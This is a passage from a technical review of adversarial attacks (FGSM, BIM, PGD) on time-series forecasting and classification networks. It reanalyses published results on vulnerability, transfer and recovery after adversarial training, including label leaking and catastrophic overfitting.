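PGD's overall lead is less secure than this suggests, because a difference of a few percentage points can evidently depend on which series the test includes. Wang and colleagues' TSFool attack builds a simplified model of the LSTM to find misclassified series that lie deep inside their true class, then moves similar, correctly classified series towards them. When the standard attacks ran only on the series that TSFool had selected, FGSM succeeded on 83.9% and PGD on 81.0%.

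Galib and Bashyal's LSTM also classified time series, and FGSM lowered its accuracy far more than BIM did. Wang and colleagues used the same type of network and found BIM stronger on most of their datasets, so the recurrent structure can't be the reason for FGSM's lead in the 2023 study.

### Which type suffers most?

In Mode and Hoque's experiments, the CNN had the largest percentage rise in RMSE under both attacks and on both datasets. The LSTM had the lowest clean error on the power data, and the GRU had a lower clean error than the CNN on share prices, so the CNN's rise was also larger than theirs in absolute terms. The CNN's result therefore isn't explained by the fact that percentages can exaggerate the vulnerability of an accurate model. Layer width doesn't easily explain it either, because the CNN had narrower layers than the recurrent models on one dataset (60 units against 100)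 and wider layers on the other (60 against 30).

Galib and Bashyal identify the GRU and the plain RNN as the most vulnerable of their seven models. The next table shows the total increase in RMSE over their five forecasting datasets. The last column shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on Eye State, their classification dataset.

| Model | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Eye State, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
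| GRU | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 22 |
| RNN | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 10 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 18 |
| CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 11 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 22 |
| LSTM | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 24 |
| Stacked LSTM | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 20 |

The models rank in nearly the same order under all three attacks. The order of the attacks also hardly depends on the model, since BIM added 64% to 72% as much error as FGSM in every row. If recurrence or convolution determined whether one step beats many, these ratios should differ between the two types of model.

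The GRU and the LSTM both use gates but are far apart in the ranking, so gating doesn't explain it. More than half of the gap between the two comes from the hurricane data, where FGSM raised RMSE by 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.10 for the stacked LSTM, but by 0.17 to 0.20 for every other model. Smaller attack budgets for the two LSTMs would produce this pattern, and Galib and Bashyal tuned the budget separately for each model.

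The ranking also depends on whether vulnerability is measured by the increase in error or by the error under attack. On the temperature data, FGSM raised the GRU's RMSE from 0.01 to 0.09 and the LSTM's from 0.03 to 0.09. The GRU is more vulnerable by the first measure, although the two models forecast equally badly under attack. The CNN-LSTM ranks worst by total RMSE under attack, mainly because its hurricane forecasts were already poor before any attack.

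For the GRU, RNN, CNN and CNN-LSTM, the published clean and attacked RMSE values on temperature are identical to those on wind speed, which makes sixteen matching pairs. This could be a coincidence at two decimal places or a copying error. Leaving out wind speed does not change the order of the models under FGSM.

On Eye State the ranking is nearly reversed. The plain RNN lost the least accuracy under FGSM and the LSTM lost the most. The RNN's clean accuracy was only 75%, so it had less to lose, but its 65% under attack was still the second highest of the seven models. A short memory could explain the RNN's small loss, since it limits the total effect of the readings. But by the same reasoning, the plain RNN should be one of the least vulnerable forecasters, and it was the second most vulnerable.

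Neither study reports how much its results vary when the same model is retrained from different initial weights. Readers therefore can't tell whether a difference comes from the model type or from the particular networks trained, especially where the totals are as close as 0.74 and 0.71.

### SegRNN and TimesNet in 2026

Su and colleagues gave every model the same settings, so their comparison of the recurrent SegRNN with the convolutional TimesNet is cleaner. The figures are increases in MSE under white-box attack.

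| Dataset | SegRNN, FGSM | SegRNN, BIM | TimesNet, FGSM | TimesNet, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.6% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Electricity | 8.3% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Traffic | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

FGSM and BIM were practically equal against SegRNN, while BIM was slightly stronger against TimesNet on two datasets. On the electricity data, that lead disappears when mean absolute error replaces MSE (4.6% for FGSM and 4.5% for BIM). SegRNN was more vulnerable than TimesNet to both attacks on the electricity data and less vulnerable to both on Traffic. On ETT, FGSM did more damage to SegRNN and BIM did more to TimesNet.

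SegRNN is also unusual for a recurrent network because it cuts the window into segments, converts each one into a list of numbers and feeds those lists to a GRU. If the segments had 12 readings each, a window of 96 would need 8 recurrent steps. If each step multiplied an input's influence by 0.675, the first segment would keep about 6% of its influence, whereas the first reading in a plain RNN with the same window would keep almost none. SegRNN's near tie between FGSM and BIM is therefore weak evidence about networks that process readings one at a time.

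Window length also affects these comparisons. Su and colleagues varied SegRNN's input from 48 to 120 readings on ETT and found that MSE fell under every attack as the window grew. They suggest that more context makes the forecasts more stable. But their rule of one change per reading also becomes stricter with longer windows, because each reading then appears in up to 120 windows instead of 48. The earlier studies used windows of 14 hours, 23 readings and 60 days, so they also differ in a way unrelated to the type of network.

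### Transfer between the two types

An input altered to fool a CNN can also worsen a recurrent model's predictions, and vice versa. In the next table, the first four rows show increases in RMSE from Mode and Hoque, and the rest show increases in MSE from Su and colleagues, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Altered on → tested on | Data | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | Power | 10.2% | 18.7% |
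| LSTM → CNN | Power | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| CNN → LSTM | Share prices | 16.9% | 24.1% |
| LSTM → CNN | Share prices | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| TimesNet → SegRNN | ETT | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| SegRNN → TimesNet | ETT | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| TimesNet → SegRNN | Electricity | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| SegRNN → TimesNet | Electricity | 3.3% | 3.4% |

Mode and Hoque found that attacks transferred worst between the LSTM and the GRU, even though these networks are similar. Inputs altered to attack the CNN transferred best on both datasets. But in Su and colleagues' tests, attacks made on the recurrent SegRNN transferred better than those made on the convolutional TimesNet, so attacks made on convolutional models do not reliably transfer better.

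On share prices, FGSM inputs made on the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 16.9% and the GRU's by 16.2%, while FGSM inputs made on those models themselves raised it by 12.9% and 13.1%. This can't happen if a forecaster has one output and is locally linear, because its own FGSM input is then the worst within the budget. The full FGSM step of 0.2 probably overshot. Gradient masking is another possible cause, but BIM used the recurrent models' own gradients and did roughly twice as much damage as FGSM, so those gradients were useful when the steps were small. FGSM may have overshot on the CNN too, because BIM beat it there by a similar ratio.

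BIM transferred better than FGSM in 2020 because it was stronger to begin with. On share prices, BIM inputs lost about a third of their average effect when moved to another model, while FGSM inputs lost almost none. BIM still did more damage because its original effect was about twice as large. BIM had no such initial advantage in Su and colleagues' tests. On the electricity data, BIM inputs made on TimesNet transferred only about half as well as FGSM inputs. On SegRNN, the two attacks found nearly the same changes, and the resulting inputs raised the other three models' MSE by an average of 6.3% for FGSM and 6.2% for BIM.

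## Was PGD really the hardest attack to recover from?

Galib and Bashyal concluded that models recover most easily from FGSM and least easily from PGD. If recovery means the share of lost performance that returns after retraining, their tables support the FGSM claim on all six datasets, but PGD was clearly the hardest to recover from on only two. They also tested each retrained model on inputs altered to fool the original model, which is usually an easier test than a new attack on the retrained one.

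### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs so that it withstands them. Mądry and colleagues define the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over the training data of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause within this budget, and FGSM, BIM and PGD each try to approximate it. The outer minimum is ordinary training with this worst-case loss in place of the loss on clean data.

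For a linear forecaster with squared error, the inner maximum is (|e| + ε·Σ|wᵢ|)², the square of the error ceiling derived earlier, so training has to keep both the clean error and the total size of the weights small.

The most damaging input depends on the model's weights, so the attack has to run again throughout training as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM inputs equally, and continually made new FGSM inputs against the current model. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from a new random point each time a training example came up. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) reports that training InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, against 40-step PGD took 22 times as long as ordinary training.

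### What Galib and Bashyal did

For each model and each attack, Galib and Bashyal trained a new model on the original training set plus an attacked copy of it. Seven models and three attacks gave 21 retrained models per dataset. The inner maximisation took one step for FGSM and five for BIM and PGD.

It isn't clear whether they generated the attacked training inputs once or regenerated them as the weights changed. They joined two training sets, which suggests they generated the inputs once, but they also describe alternating the inner steps with a single gradient descent step on the weights, which suggests they regenerated them.

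They describe the test more clearly. They evaluated each new model on the "original perturbed testing data", the inputs they had already altered to attack the old model (*frozen examples*). In effect, the attack was white-box before retraining and a transfer from the old model to the new one afterward.

### Why frozen examples can overstate recovery

The linear forecaster from the earlier example shows the problem. FGSM changed its window from (0.50, 0.60, 0.70) to (0.60, 0.50, 0.80) and raised its error to 0.19. Suppose retraining changes the weights to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The new model forecasts 0.50 for both the clean window and the frozen one, which is exactly right.

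But if an attacker raises all three readings by 0.1, the retrained model forecasts 0.58. Retraining has made the model more robust, reducing its worst error from 0.19 to 0.08. The frozen test would make it look immune because it has learned weights that cancel out only one particular perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on their hardened classifier of colour photographs, which was 87.3% accurate on clean images:

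| Attack | Accuracy on examples made against an undefended copy | Accuracy under a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% | 50.0% |

The retrained classifier seems to have recovered almost completely when tested on examples transferred from the undefended copy, but new attacks lowered its performance by more than 30 percentage points. PGD did slightly less damage than FGSM with the transferred examples but more with new ones, so a ranking based on transferred examples may not hold for an attacker who has access to the retrained model.

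Some of the apparent recovery may also have nothing to do with adversarial training, because attacks usually weaken when transferred to another model. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked the photograph classifier Inception v3 with a one-step attack similar to FGSM. Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of the altered images, while Inception v4, another undefended network, misclassified 39.2% of the same images. To separate the effect of transfer from that of adversarial training, Galib and Bashyal would have needed to retrain the same model from new random weights on clean data alone, then test it on the frozen examples as a control.

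Frozen examples, made against the original model, can also be the harder test. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier against FGSM, and its error rate was 17.9% under a new FGSM attack and 19.6% on frozen examples. Tramèr and colleagues found a larger gap with Inception v3. After training against one-step attacks, it misclassified 26.6% of images under a new attack and 35.6% of images altered to fool the undefended version. Training had caused gradient masking, which weakened the new attack.

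Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that resisting attacks not adapted to the defence is "necessary but not sufficient". The recovery figures below therefore show only how well the new models resist old attacks, not how well they would resist new ones.

### Recovery recalculated from the tables

Galib and Bashyal report performance before the attack, under attack and after adversarial training, but they don't combine these into a measure of recovery. For accuracy, the share of the loss regained is

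(accuracy after retraining − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

A share of 0 means retraining regained nothing, and a share of 1 means the new model does as well on the attacked data as the old one did on clean data. The calculation for RMSE is the same with the signs reversed.

On Eye State, the seven models averaged 78.86% accuracy on clean data, 62.29% under PGD and 66.57% after retraining. Retraining recovered 4.28 of the 16.57 points lost, or 26%.

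Averaging the models' accuracies before dividing is better, because the recovered share becomes unstable when an attack does little damage. On Eye State, BIM lowered the plain RNN's accuracy by only two points, from 75% to 73%, and after retraining it was 66%, which gives a share of −350%. Averaging the seven models' separate shares would put recovery from BIM on this dataset at 49% instead of 90%.

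The next table gives the share regained alongside the performance after retraining, which is RMSE for the forecasting datasets and accuracy for Eye State.

| Dataset | Regained: FGSM | BIM | PGD | After retraining: FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 82% | 58% | 57% | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Humidity | 49% | 26% | 32% | 0.094 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| Wind speed | 65% | 42% | 50% | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
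| Electricity use | 86% | 75% | 71% | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| Hurricanes | 41% | 35% | 35% | 0.327 | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Eye State | 96% | 90% | 26% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 66.6% |

Judged by the share regained, BIM and PGD were both harder to recover from than FGSM on every dataset, though the difference was small for BIM on Eye State and for both attacks on hurricanes. PGD was by far the hardest on Eye State. On electricity use, the share regained after PGD was only slightly lower than after BIM, but PGD left the most error on all seven models, as it did on Eye State.

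On the five forecasting datasets, there is little evidence that PGD was the hardest attack to recover from. BIM left the most error on temperature, humidity and wind speed, and FGSM left slightly more than the others on hurricanes. The average share regained across the five was 65% for FGSM, 47% for BIM and 49% for PGD. PGD's average across all six datasets is lower than BIM's only because of Eye State.

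The error left after retraining also depends on how strong the original attack was. BIM left the least error on electricity use partly because it had done the least damage there before retraining.

Rounding to two decimals adds further uncertainty. For the LSTM on Eye State, Galib and Bashyal give more precise accuracies in their text: 82.46% on clean data, 62.43% under PGD and 65.13% after retraining. The recovery is 13.5% with these values, but 15% with the rounded values in their table.

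The problem is worse in forecasting, where the errors are only a few hundredths. On the temperature data, the LSTM's RMSE was 0.03 clean, 0.06 under PGD and 0.04 after retraining, so retraining removed 67% of the error PGD added. With unrounded values, that share could be anywhere between 33% and 100%. Averaging over seven models reduces this uncertainty, but the one-point gap between BIM and PGD on temperature is still too small to show which attack was harder to recover from.

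### Do the LSTM and GRU recover best?

Galib and Bashyal also say that the LSTM and the GRU recover slightly better than the other models. The table below shows the share regained, calculated for the three attacks combined on each dataset and then averaged over the datasets. The last column gives the average RMSE after retraining on the forecasting data.

| Model | Regained, six datasets | Regained, without hurricanes | RMSE after retraining |
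|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 61% | 69% | 0.165 |
| GRU | 60% | 59% | 0.103 |
| CNN | 58% | 60% | 0.106 |
| ConvLSTM | 55% | 59% | 0.115 |
| Stacked LSTM | 54% | 61% | 0.111 |
| LSTM | 53% | 64% | 0.109 |
| RNN | 43% | 43% | 0.109 |

The claim is fairly well supported for the GRU, which regained nearly the highest share and had the lowest error after retraining. The LSTM ranked sixth of seven. It regained nothing overall on hurricanes, where its RMSE under PGD rose from 0.28 to 0.30 after retraining. Without that dataset, it ranks second.

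The plain RNN ranks low because of Eye State, where retraining reduced its accuracy under both BIM and PGD. On the five forecasting datasets alone, it regained 56%, more than the LSTM's 50%. Because one dataset can move a model this far, the ranking is weak evidence about whether recurrent or convolutional networks recover better.

### Clean accuracy, cross-tests and repeated runs

Galib and Bashyal do not report how the retrained models perform on clean data. A retrained forecaster with an RMSE of 0.30 under attack might have an RMSE of 0.20 on clean data, in which case it is still vulnerable, or 0.29, in which case the attack has almost no effect but the model has become a poor forecaster. The hurricane results could include both cases.

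Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, do report clean errors. They added FGSM or BIM inputs to the training data of two LSTM-based forecasters, one predicting household power use and the other the number of days until a hard disk fails.

| Data | Attack | Clean RMSE before | Clean RMSE after | RMSE on attacked data after |
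|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | FGSM | 0.0764 | 0.0761 | 0.0847 |
| Power | BIM | 0.0764 | 0.0802 | 0.0949 |
| Hard disks | FGSM | 0.0715 | 0.0206 | 0.0313 |
| Hard disks | BIM | 0.0715 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |

On the power data, BIM left more error than FGSM, but on the hard disks it left less. The hard-disk models also became much better at forecasting clean data. Their low errors under attack therefore reflect a general improvement as well as greater robustness, and the share regained would exceed 100%.

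Krishan and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced RMSE by up to 72.41% on the power data. That figure matches the drop from 0.291, the average RMSE under BIM before retraining, to 0.080, the retrained model's RMSE on *clean* data. On attacked data, the RMSE fell to 0.095, a reduction of about 67%.

Galib and Bashyal also tested each retrained model only against the attack used to train it. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is likely to overestimate robustness, because a defence can become tuned to one attack. These tests also can't show whether PGD inputs are harder to resist or PGD training works less well. Testing every retrained model against all three attacks would distinguish between these explanations.

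Han's experiments provide part of such a test, because he trained his models only against PGD and then tested them against all three attacks. He used InceptionTime on the UCR archive and ResNet18, another convolutional network, on a selection of the archive's datasets. The attack budget was 0.1.

| Model | Attack | Clean accuracy before | Under attack before | Under attack after | Share regained |
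|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | FGSM | 82.3% | 48.6% | 57.9% | 28% |
| InceptionTime | BIM | 82.3% | 45.3% | 57.7% | 34% |
| InceptionTime | PGD | 82.3% | 43.7% | 53.8% | 26% |
| ResNet18 | FGSM | 80.7% | 50.0% | 64.8% | 48% |
| ResNet18 | BIM | 80.7% | 49.2% | 64.2% | 48% |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 80.7% | 49.5% | 64.3% | 47% |

Clean accuracy after training was 80.7% for InceptionTime and 80.0% for ResNet18, so neither lost much. PGD was the hardest attack to recover from on InceptionTime, but by only two points over FGSM, and the three attacks were practically level on ResNet18. When the training attack stays the same, the large advantage in recovery from FGSM disappears. This suggests that the advantage in the 2023 study may be partly due to how the models were trained, though the models, data and settings also differ. Han calls the attacks white-box but does not say whether he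 made new ones for each defended model.

After training, InceptionTime's accuracy differed by nearly four points between BIM and PGD, which is also hard to explain. Han gives both attacks the same step size and number of steps, and his random starts cover only 1% of the budget, so the two should produce almost the same inputs.

Repeated training runs would show how much of such a gap is chance. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their final digit classifier five times from different random seeds, and its error rate on clean data was 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in the fifth. Galib and Bashyal report no such repeats, so the smaller differences in their recovery figures could also be chance.

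## Why would training against an iterative attack recover less?

The models that Galib and Bashyal retrained recovered less after BIM and PGD than after FGSM, and no single mechanism explains why. FGSM makes regular changes that a network could learn to recognise or ignore, but BIM's changes can be just as regular. Galib and Bashyal suggest that PGD's random start makes recovery harder, but that can't explain the result for BIM, which has no random start. Experiments on photographs show that recovery from FGSM can be false, because a retrained network can make the attack fail without becoming robust. That effect can't directly raise a score on frozen examples, though.

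### Label leaking

FGSM's changes all have size ε, and their signs depend only on the model, the window and the target. If those stay the same, so does the perturbation. A network that trains on many such perturbations may learn to recognise them.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this on photographs. They trained the Inception v3 classifier on batches in which half the images were altered by a one-step attack, then tested it against the same attack. The budgets below are on the 255-point pixel scale.

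| Attack used in training and testing | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on FGSM was about ten points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this *label leaking*. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the change it makes to the image carries information about that label. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

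The second attack in the table steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability instead of using the true label, and the effect disappears. It also disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more diverse and harder to predict. If the effect occurred in the 2023 study, it would make recovery from FGSM look better than recovery from BIM or PGD.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation, because it reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the true label. It argues that training can reshape the loss so that a step in the FGSM direction, which is meant to raise the loss, slightly lowers it.

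The two accounts lead to different predictions for frozen examples, which were produced using the old network's gradients. These examples would still contain a recognisable pattern, but a misleading gradient in the new network would not affect them.

### Could a forecaster learn the same trick?

An FGSM perturbation reveals less about the true value in forecasting than about the label in classification. The gradient of the squared error is 2(ŷ − y) times the gradient of the forecast, so the true value affects only the overall sign of the perturbation. FGSM adds one pattern of +ε and −ε if the forecast is too high, and the opposite pattern if it is too low. A network can learn from the pattern whether the original forecast was too high or too low, but not by how much.

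The pattern can be easy to detect. Suppose its signs alternate from one reading to the next, and the series changes slowly, with readings between 0 and 1. If a network alternately adds and subtracts the 23 readings in a clean window, neighbouring readings nearly cancel and the result stays roughly between 0 and 1. FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises or lowers the result by 2.3, which moves it outside that range.

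A forecaster that detects the direction of the shift can undo it completely. The direction also gives the sign of the old model's clean error, so the forecaster can reduce that error too. If the clean errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, using the sign to correct each prediction by the average error size would cut the RMSE by about 40%. Strong leaking in a forecaster therefore shows up as a lower error on attacked data than on clean data.

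In a two-class task, the direction of the perturbation can reveal the true class. On a linear classifier, FGSM always pushes the score away from the true class, so a network that detects the direction can determine the class from it.

The time-series results show no sign of strong leaking. In Galib and Bashyal's 35 forecasting results, training on FGSM never brought the RMSE under attack below the original model's RMSE on clean data. On Eye State, the highest accuracy after FGSM training was 82%, whereas a network that could identify the class from the perturbation should come close to 100%. Krishan and colleagues retrained four LSTM forecasters on attacked inputs, and all four had a higher error on attacked data than on clean data.

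A regular perturbation can also help without leaking anything, because a network can learn to ignore the pattern. The linear forecaster that appeared immune to its frozen FGSM input did this by learning new weights that made the three changes cancel. Cancelling one fixed pattern puts only one condition on the weights, which leaves a forecaster with 23 inputs plenty of freedom to fit the data. This is harder for neural networks, because the signs of the perturbation can vary from window to window.

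This explanation doesn't fit BIM well, because on a nearly linear forecaster BIM's pattern should be as easy to ignore as FGSM's. On Galib and Bashyal's temperature, humidity and wind-speed data, where the two attacks did almost equal damage, error after retraining was higher for BIM than for FGSM in 17 of 21 results and lower in one. The two attacks may still have produced different inputs, but the regularity of the test inputs is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference.

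### How much variety does a random start add?

Galib and Bashyal write that PGD's "random initialization and random restarts might make it harder for recovery". The idea is that PGD can perturb each window in many ways, and a training set with one attacked copy of each window covers few of them. The test inputs come from different random starts.

PGD's random start could explain the weaker recovery only on Eye State, where models recovered almost fully after training against FGSM or BIM but poorly after training against PGD. On the five forecasting datasets, models recovered about as little after training against BIM, which has no random start, as after training against PGD.

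The random start also adds little variety if the model is locally linear. Galib and Bashyal trained with five PGD steps, which gives a reach ratio of at least 1.67. If the model is locally linear, at least 83% of readings therefore end at the more damaging edge, and the rest end at least two thirds of the way from their original value to that edge.

Suppose a forecaster gives 23 readings equally large weights and has learned to cancel FGSM's pattern. The uneven part of a PGD perturbation would still shift its forecast, but typically by only 1.5% of the shift FGSM would cause without the cancellation. Even at a reach ratio of 1, the figure would be 7%. A random start may reverse the whole pattern by moving the forecast past its target, but a network that cancels the pattern also cancels the reversed one.

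Variety in the attack's results matters more when the loss is strongly curved. On the ripple-shaped loss described earlier, different random starts led to different peaks, and learning to resist the result at one peak would not protect the model against the others. This could have happened on Eye State. Restarts would then reduce the variety somewhat, because the attacker keeps only the most damaging result.

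### When the recovery is false

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network can achieve a low training loss against FGSM in two ways. It can become robust, so that no input within the budget causes a high loss. Or its loss surface can curve near the data so that a single gradient step finds only weak perturbations, even though damaging inputs still exist within the budget. They call the second outcome a *degenerate minimum*.

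They found evidence of it in an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against one-step attacks. The table shows the share of images that this model and an ordinary Inception v3 each misclassified, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the pixel scale.

| New attack on the network | Ordinary network | After one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
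| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Training seems to have greatly reduced the error under the one-step attack, but most of the gain disappears when the attack begins with a small random step. On the retrained network, that random step helped the attacker more than an extra gradient step did. The gradients' average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in less useful directions.

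The perturbations had become weaker. Inputs made on the retrained network fooled another network, Inception v4, 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for inputs made on the ordinary one. Label leaking can't be the whole cause, because Tramèr and colleagues avoided it when they trained digit classifiers by using the predicted class instead of the true label, and FGSM still produced a much smaller share of the loss that an iterative attack could reach.

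Wong, Rice and Kolter described a sudden version of this failure in *Fast is better than free* (2020) and named it *catastrophic overfitting*. A network trained against FGSM gains some robustness to PGD, then loses all of it within a short stretch of training. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a convolutional classifier of small colour photographs, around the 23rd pass through the training data.

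| Measure on the test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a new FGSM attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under a new PGD attack | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

*Gradient alignment* is the average cosine between the gradient at the original input and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear throughout that region and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Before the collapse, PGD's average loss exceeded FGSM's by at most 5%. Afterwards, a researcher testing only with FGSM would have concluded that the network had become far more robust.

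Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which responds weakly to smooth areas and strongly to fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

A one-dimensional CNN could learn a similar filter, with weights −1, 2 and −1. This filter outputs zero on a series that rises or falls steadily, and 0.4 or −0.4 on a perturbation that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. With a suitable bias, its ReLU would output zero for smooth clean data and positive values for attacked data. The filter could then detect the attack and also make the gradient at the clean window a poor guide to nearby inputs.

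### Step size and the random start

Large, fixed-size perturbations make catastrophic overfitting more likely. Wong and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of photographs using different versions of FGSM with a budget of 8, then attacked them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8 | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 38.86% |
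| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 50.69% |

Here the random start made training more successful, the opposite of what Galib and Bashyal suggest. Wong and colleagues argue that it helps because training inputs need to be varied enough to cover the whole permitted region. A step of 16 is twice the budget, so it moves every pixel to an edge of its permitted range from any starting point and removes that variety.

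Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training against PGD after setting every pixel's change to +ε or −ε. All the changes were then the same size, but accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. The benefit therefore came from using several steps to choose the signs rather than from covering the interior of the region.

They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, so the one-step approximation is more accurate. With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the typical change is about 7, so they trained with FGSM from the original image using a step of 7. This gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also reports that FGSM training with a step of 4 avoided catastrophic overfitting.

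A random start only raises the budget at which catastrophic overfitting occurs. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, training with a random start worked up to a budget of 9, compared with 6 for plain FGSM, but accuracy under PGD was zero at a budget of 10. Two-step PGD training failed in the same way at larger budgets. However, even plain FGSM training doesn't always cause catastrophic overfitting. It didn't on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, at budgets of 2 and 4.

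### What could affect a test on frozen examples?

A degenerate minimum or catastrophic overfitting in the new network can't weaken test inputs made on the old one. Either could still affect the result through training, depending on how Galib and Bashyal made their attacked training inputs.

If the 2023 study regenerated the inputs as the weights changed, the network could have learned weights for which FGSM produces weak inputs, and so had little practice with strong ones. It would then do worse on frozen FGSM inputs, which are stronger because they were made with the old network's gradients. Inception v3 did so after one-step training, as the previous section described. This would make recovery from FGSM poor on frozen examples, but the study found that recovery was best from FGSM.

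If Galib and Bashyal made the training inputs only once, training the new network couldn't have made those inputs weaker. Tramèr and colleagues used this idea in *ensemble adversarial training*, which adds inputs made on fixed, already trained networks. With three such networks, Inception v3's worst error on transferred attacks was 33.4%, compared with 40.8% after ordinary one-step training. But its error under a one-step attack made on the trained network itself rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, and iterative attacks made on that network remained about as damaging as before. Training on fixed inputs can therefore improve results on tests whose inputs were made in advance without protecting against an attacker who has access to the new network.

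A fixed training set would also make it easier for the retrained network to ignore a regular pattern, because the same original network would have produced it in both the training and test inputs. This could explain the good recovery from FGSM, but a fixed set should have helped just as much against BIM on the three datasets where the two attacks did equal damage.

Iterative attacks might be harder to train against. Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on iterative examples and thought much larger networks might be necessary. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later scaled PGD training to the same network type and image dataset, so Kurakin's failure may not reflect a general limit. This explanation is also most plausible if the iterative attack is stronger, but on the 2023 forecasting data BIM and PGD usually did no more damage than FGSM.

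A mismatch between the training and test settings could also explain the gap. The training attacks took five steps. If the test attacks took a different number, the models were trained against one version of BIM or PGD and tested against another. When steps are large, adding or removing even one can change the result, as it did on the hill and the ripple.

### Evidence from other time-series defences

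Galib and Bashyal cite a 2020 benchmark by Siddiqui and colleagues, which compared adversarial training, TRADES and feature denoising as defences for a single time-series classifier. It used FGSM, PGD and three black-box attacks. The benchmark studied only classification, so it can't show whether the 2023 forecasting results are typical.

In Krishan and colleagues' forecasting results, adversarial training recovered a larger share of the lost performance after FGSM on household power data, but after BIM on hard-disk data. On the household power data, BIM did more damage than FGSM at all five budgets from 0.05 to 0.25, using a step size of 0.01 and enough steps for a reach ratio of about 1.2. As a share of the average damage over those budgets, adversarial training recovered 95% for FGSM and 91% for BIM. On the hard-disk data, the shares were 128% and 133%, exceeding 100% because the retrained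 models had also become better at forecasting clean data.

Krishan and colleagues think that BIM's wider range of changes helps a model learn to identify noisy outliers, whereas Galib and Bashyal suggest that variety hinders recovery. Krishan and colleagues say that BIM training gave the more resilient model on both datasets. On the power data, however, it reduced the RMSE under attack only slightly more than FGSM training did (67% against 65%), and the remaining error was higher than with FGSM training.

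As a second defence, they perturbed the gradients inside the network during training instead of the input data, by either a fixed or a random amount.

| Data | Attack | RMSE, fixed size | RMSE, random size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | FGSM | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| Power | BIM | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| Hard disks | FGSM | 0.142 | 0.146 |
| Hard disks | BIM | 0.093 | 0.046 |

On the power data, neither the choice of attack used in training nor randomizing its size made much difference. On the hard-disk data, training against BIM left less error than training against FGSM, and random sizes halved it. Training against FGSM left an error above 0.124, the RMSE that the smallest-budget FGSM attack had caused in the undefended model.

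Han's classifiers, which trained only against PGD, recovered about equally well from FGSM and PGD. A network may therefore need to train on FGSM to benefit from the regularity of FGSM perturbations.

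## How should the three attacks be compared?

A fair comparison uses the same perturbation budget, loss and target for FGSM, BIM and PGD, and tunes the iterative attacks until more steps do no further damage. The attack code also has to be tested, because a one-character mistake can make BIM look many times weaker than FGSM. Whether a model recovers after retraining has to be tested separately, with new attacks generated against each retrained model.

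### Measuring the damage

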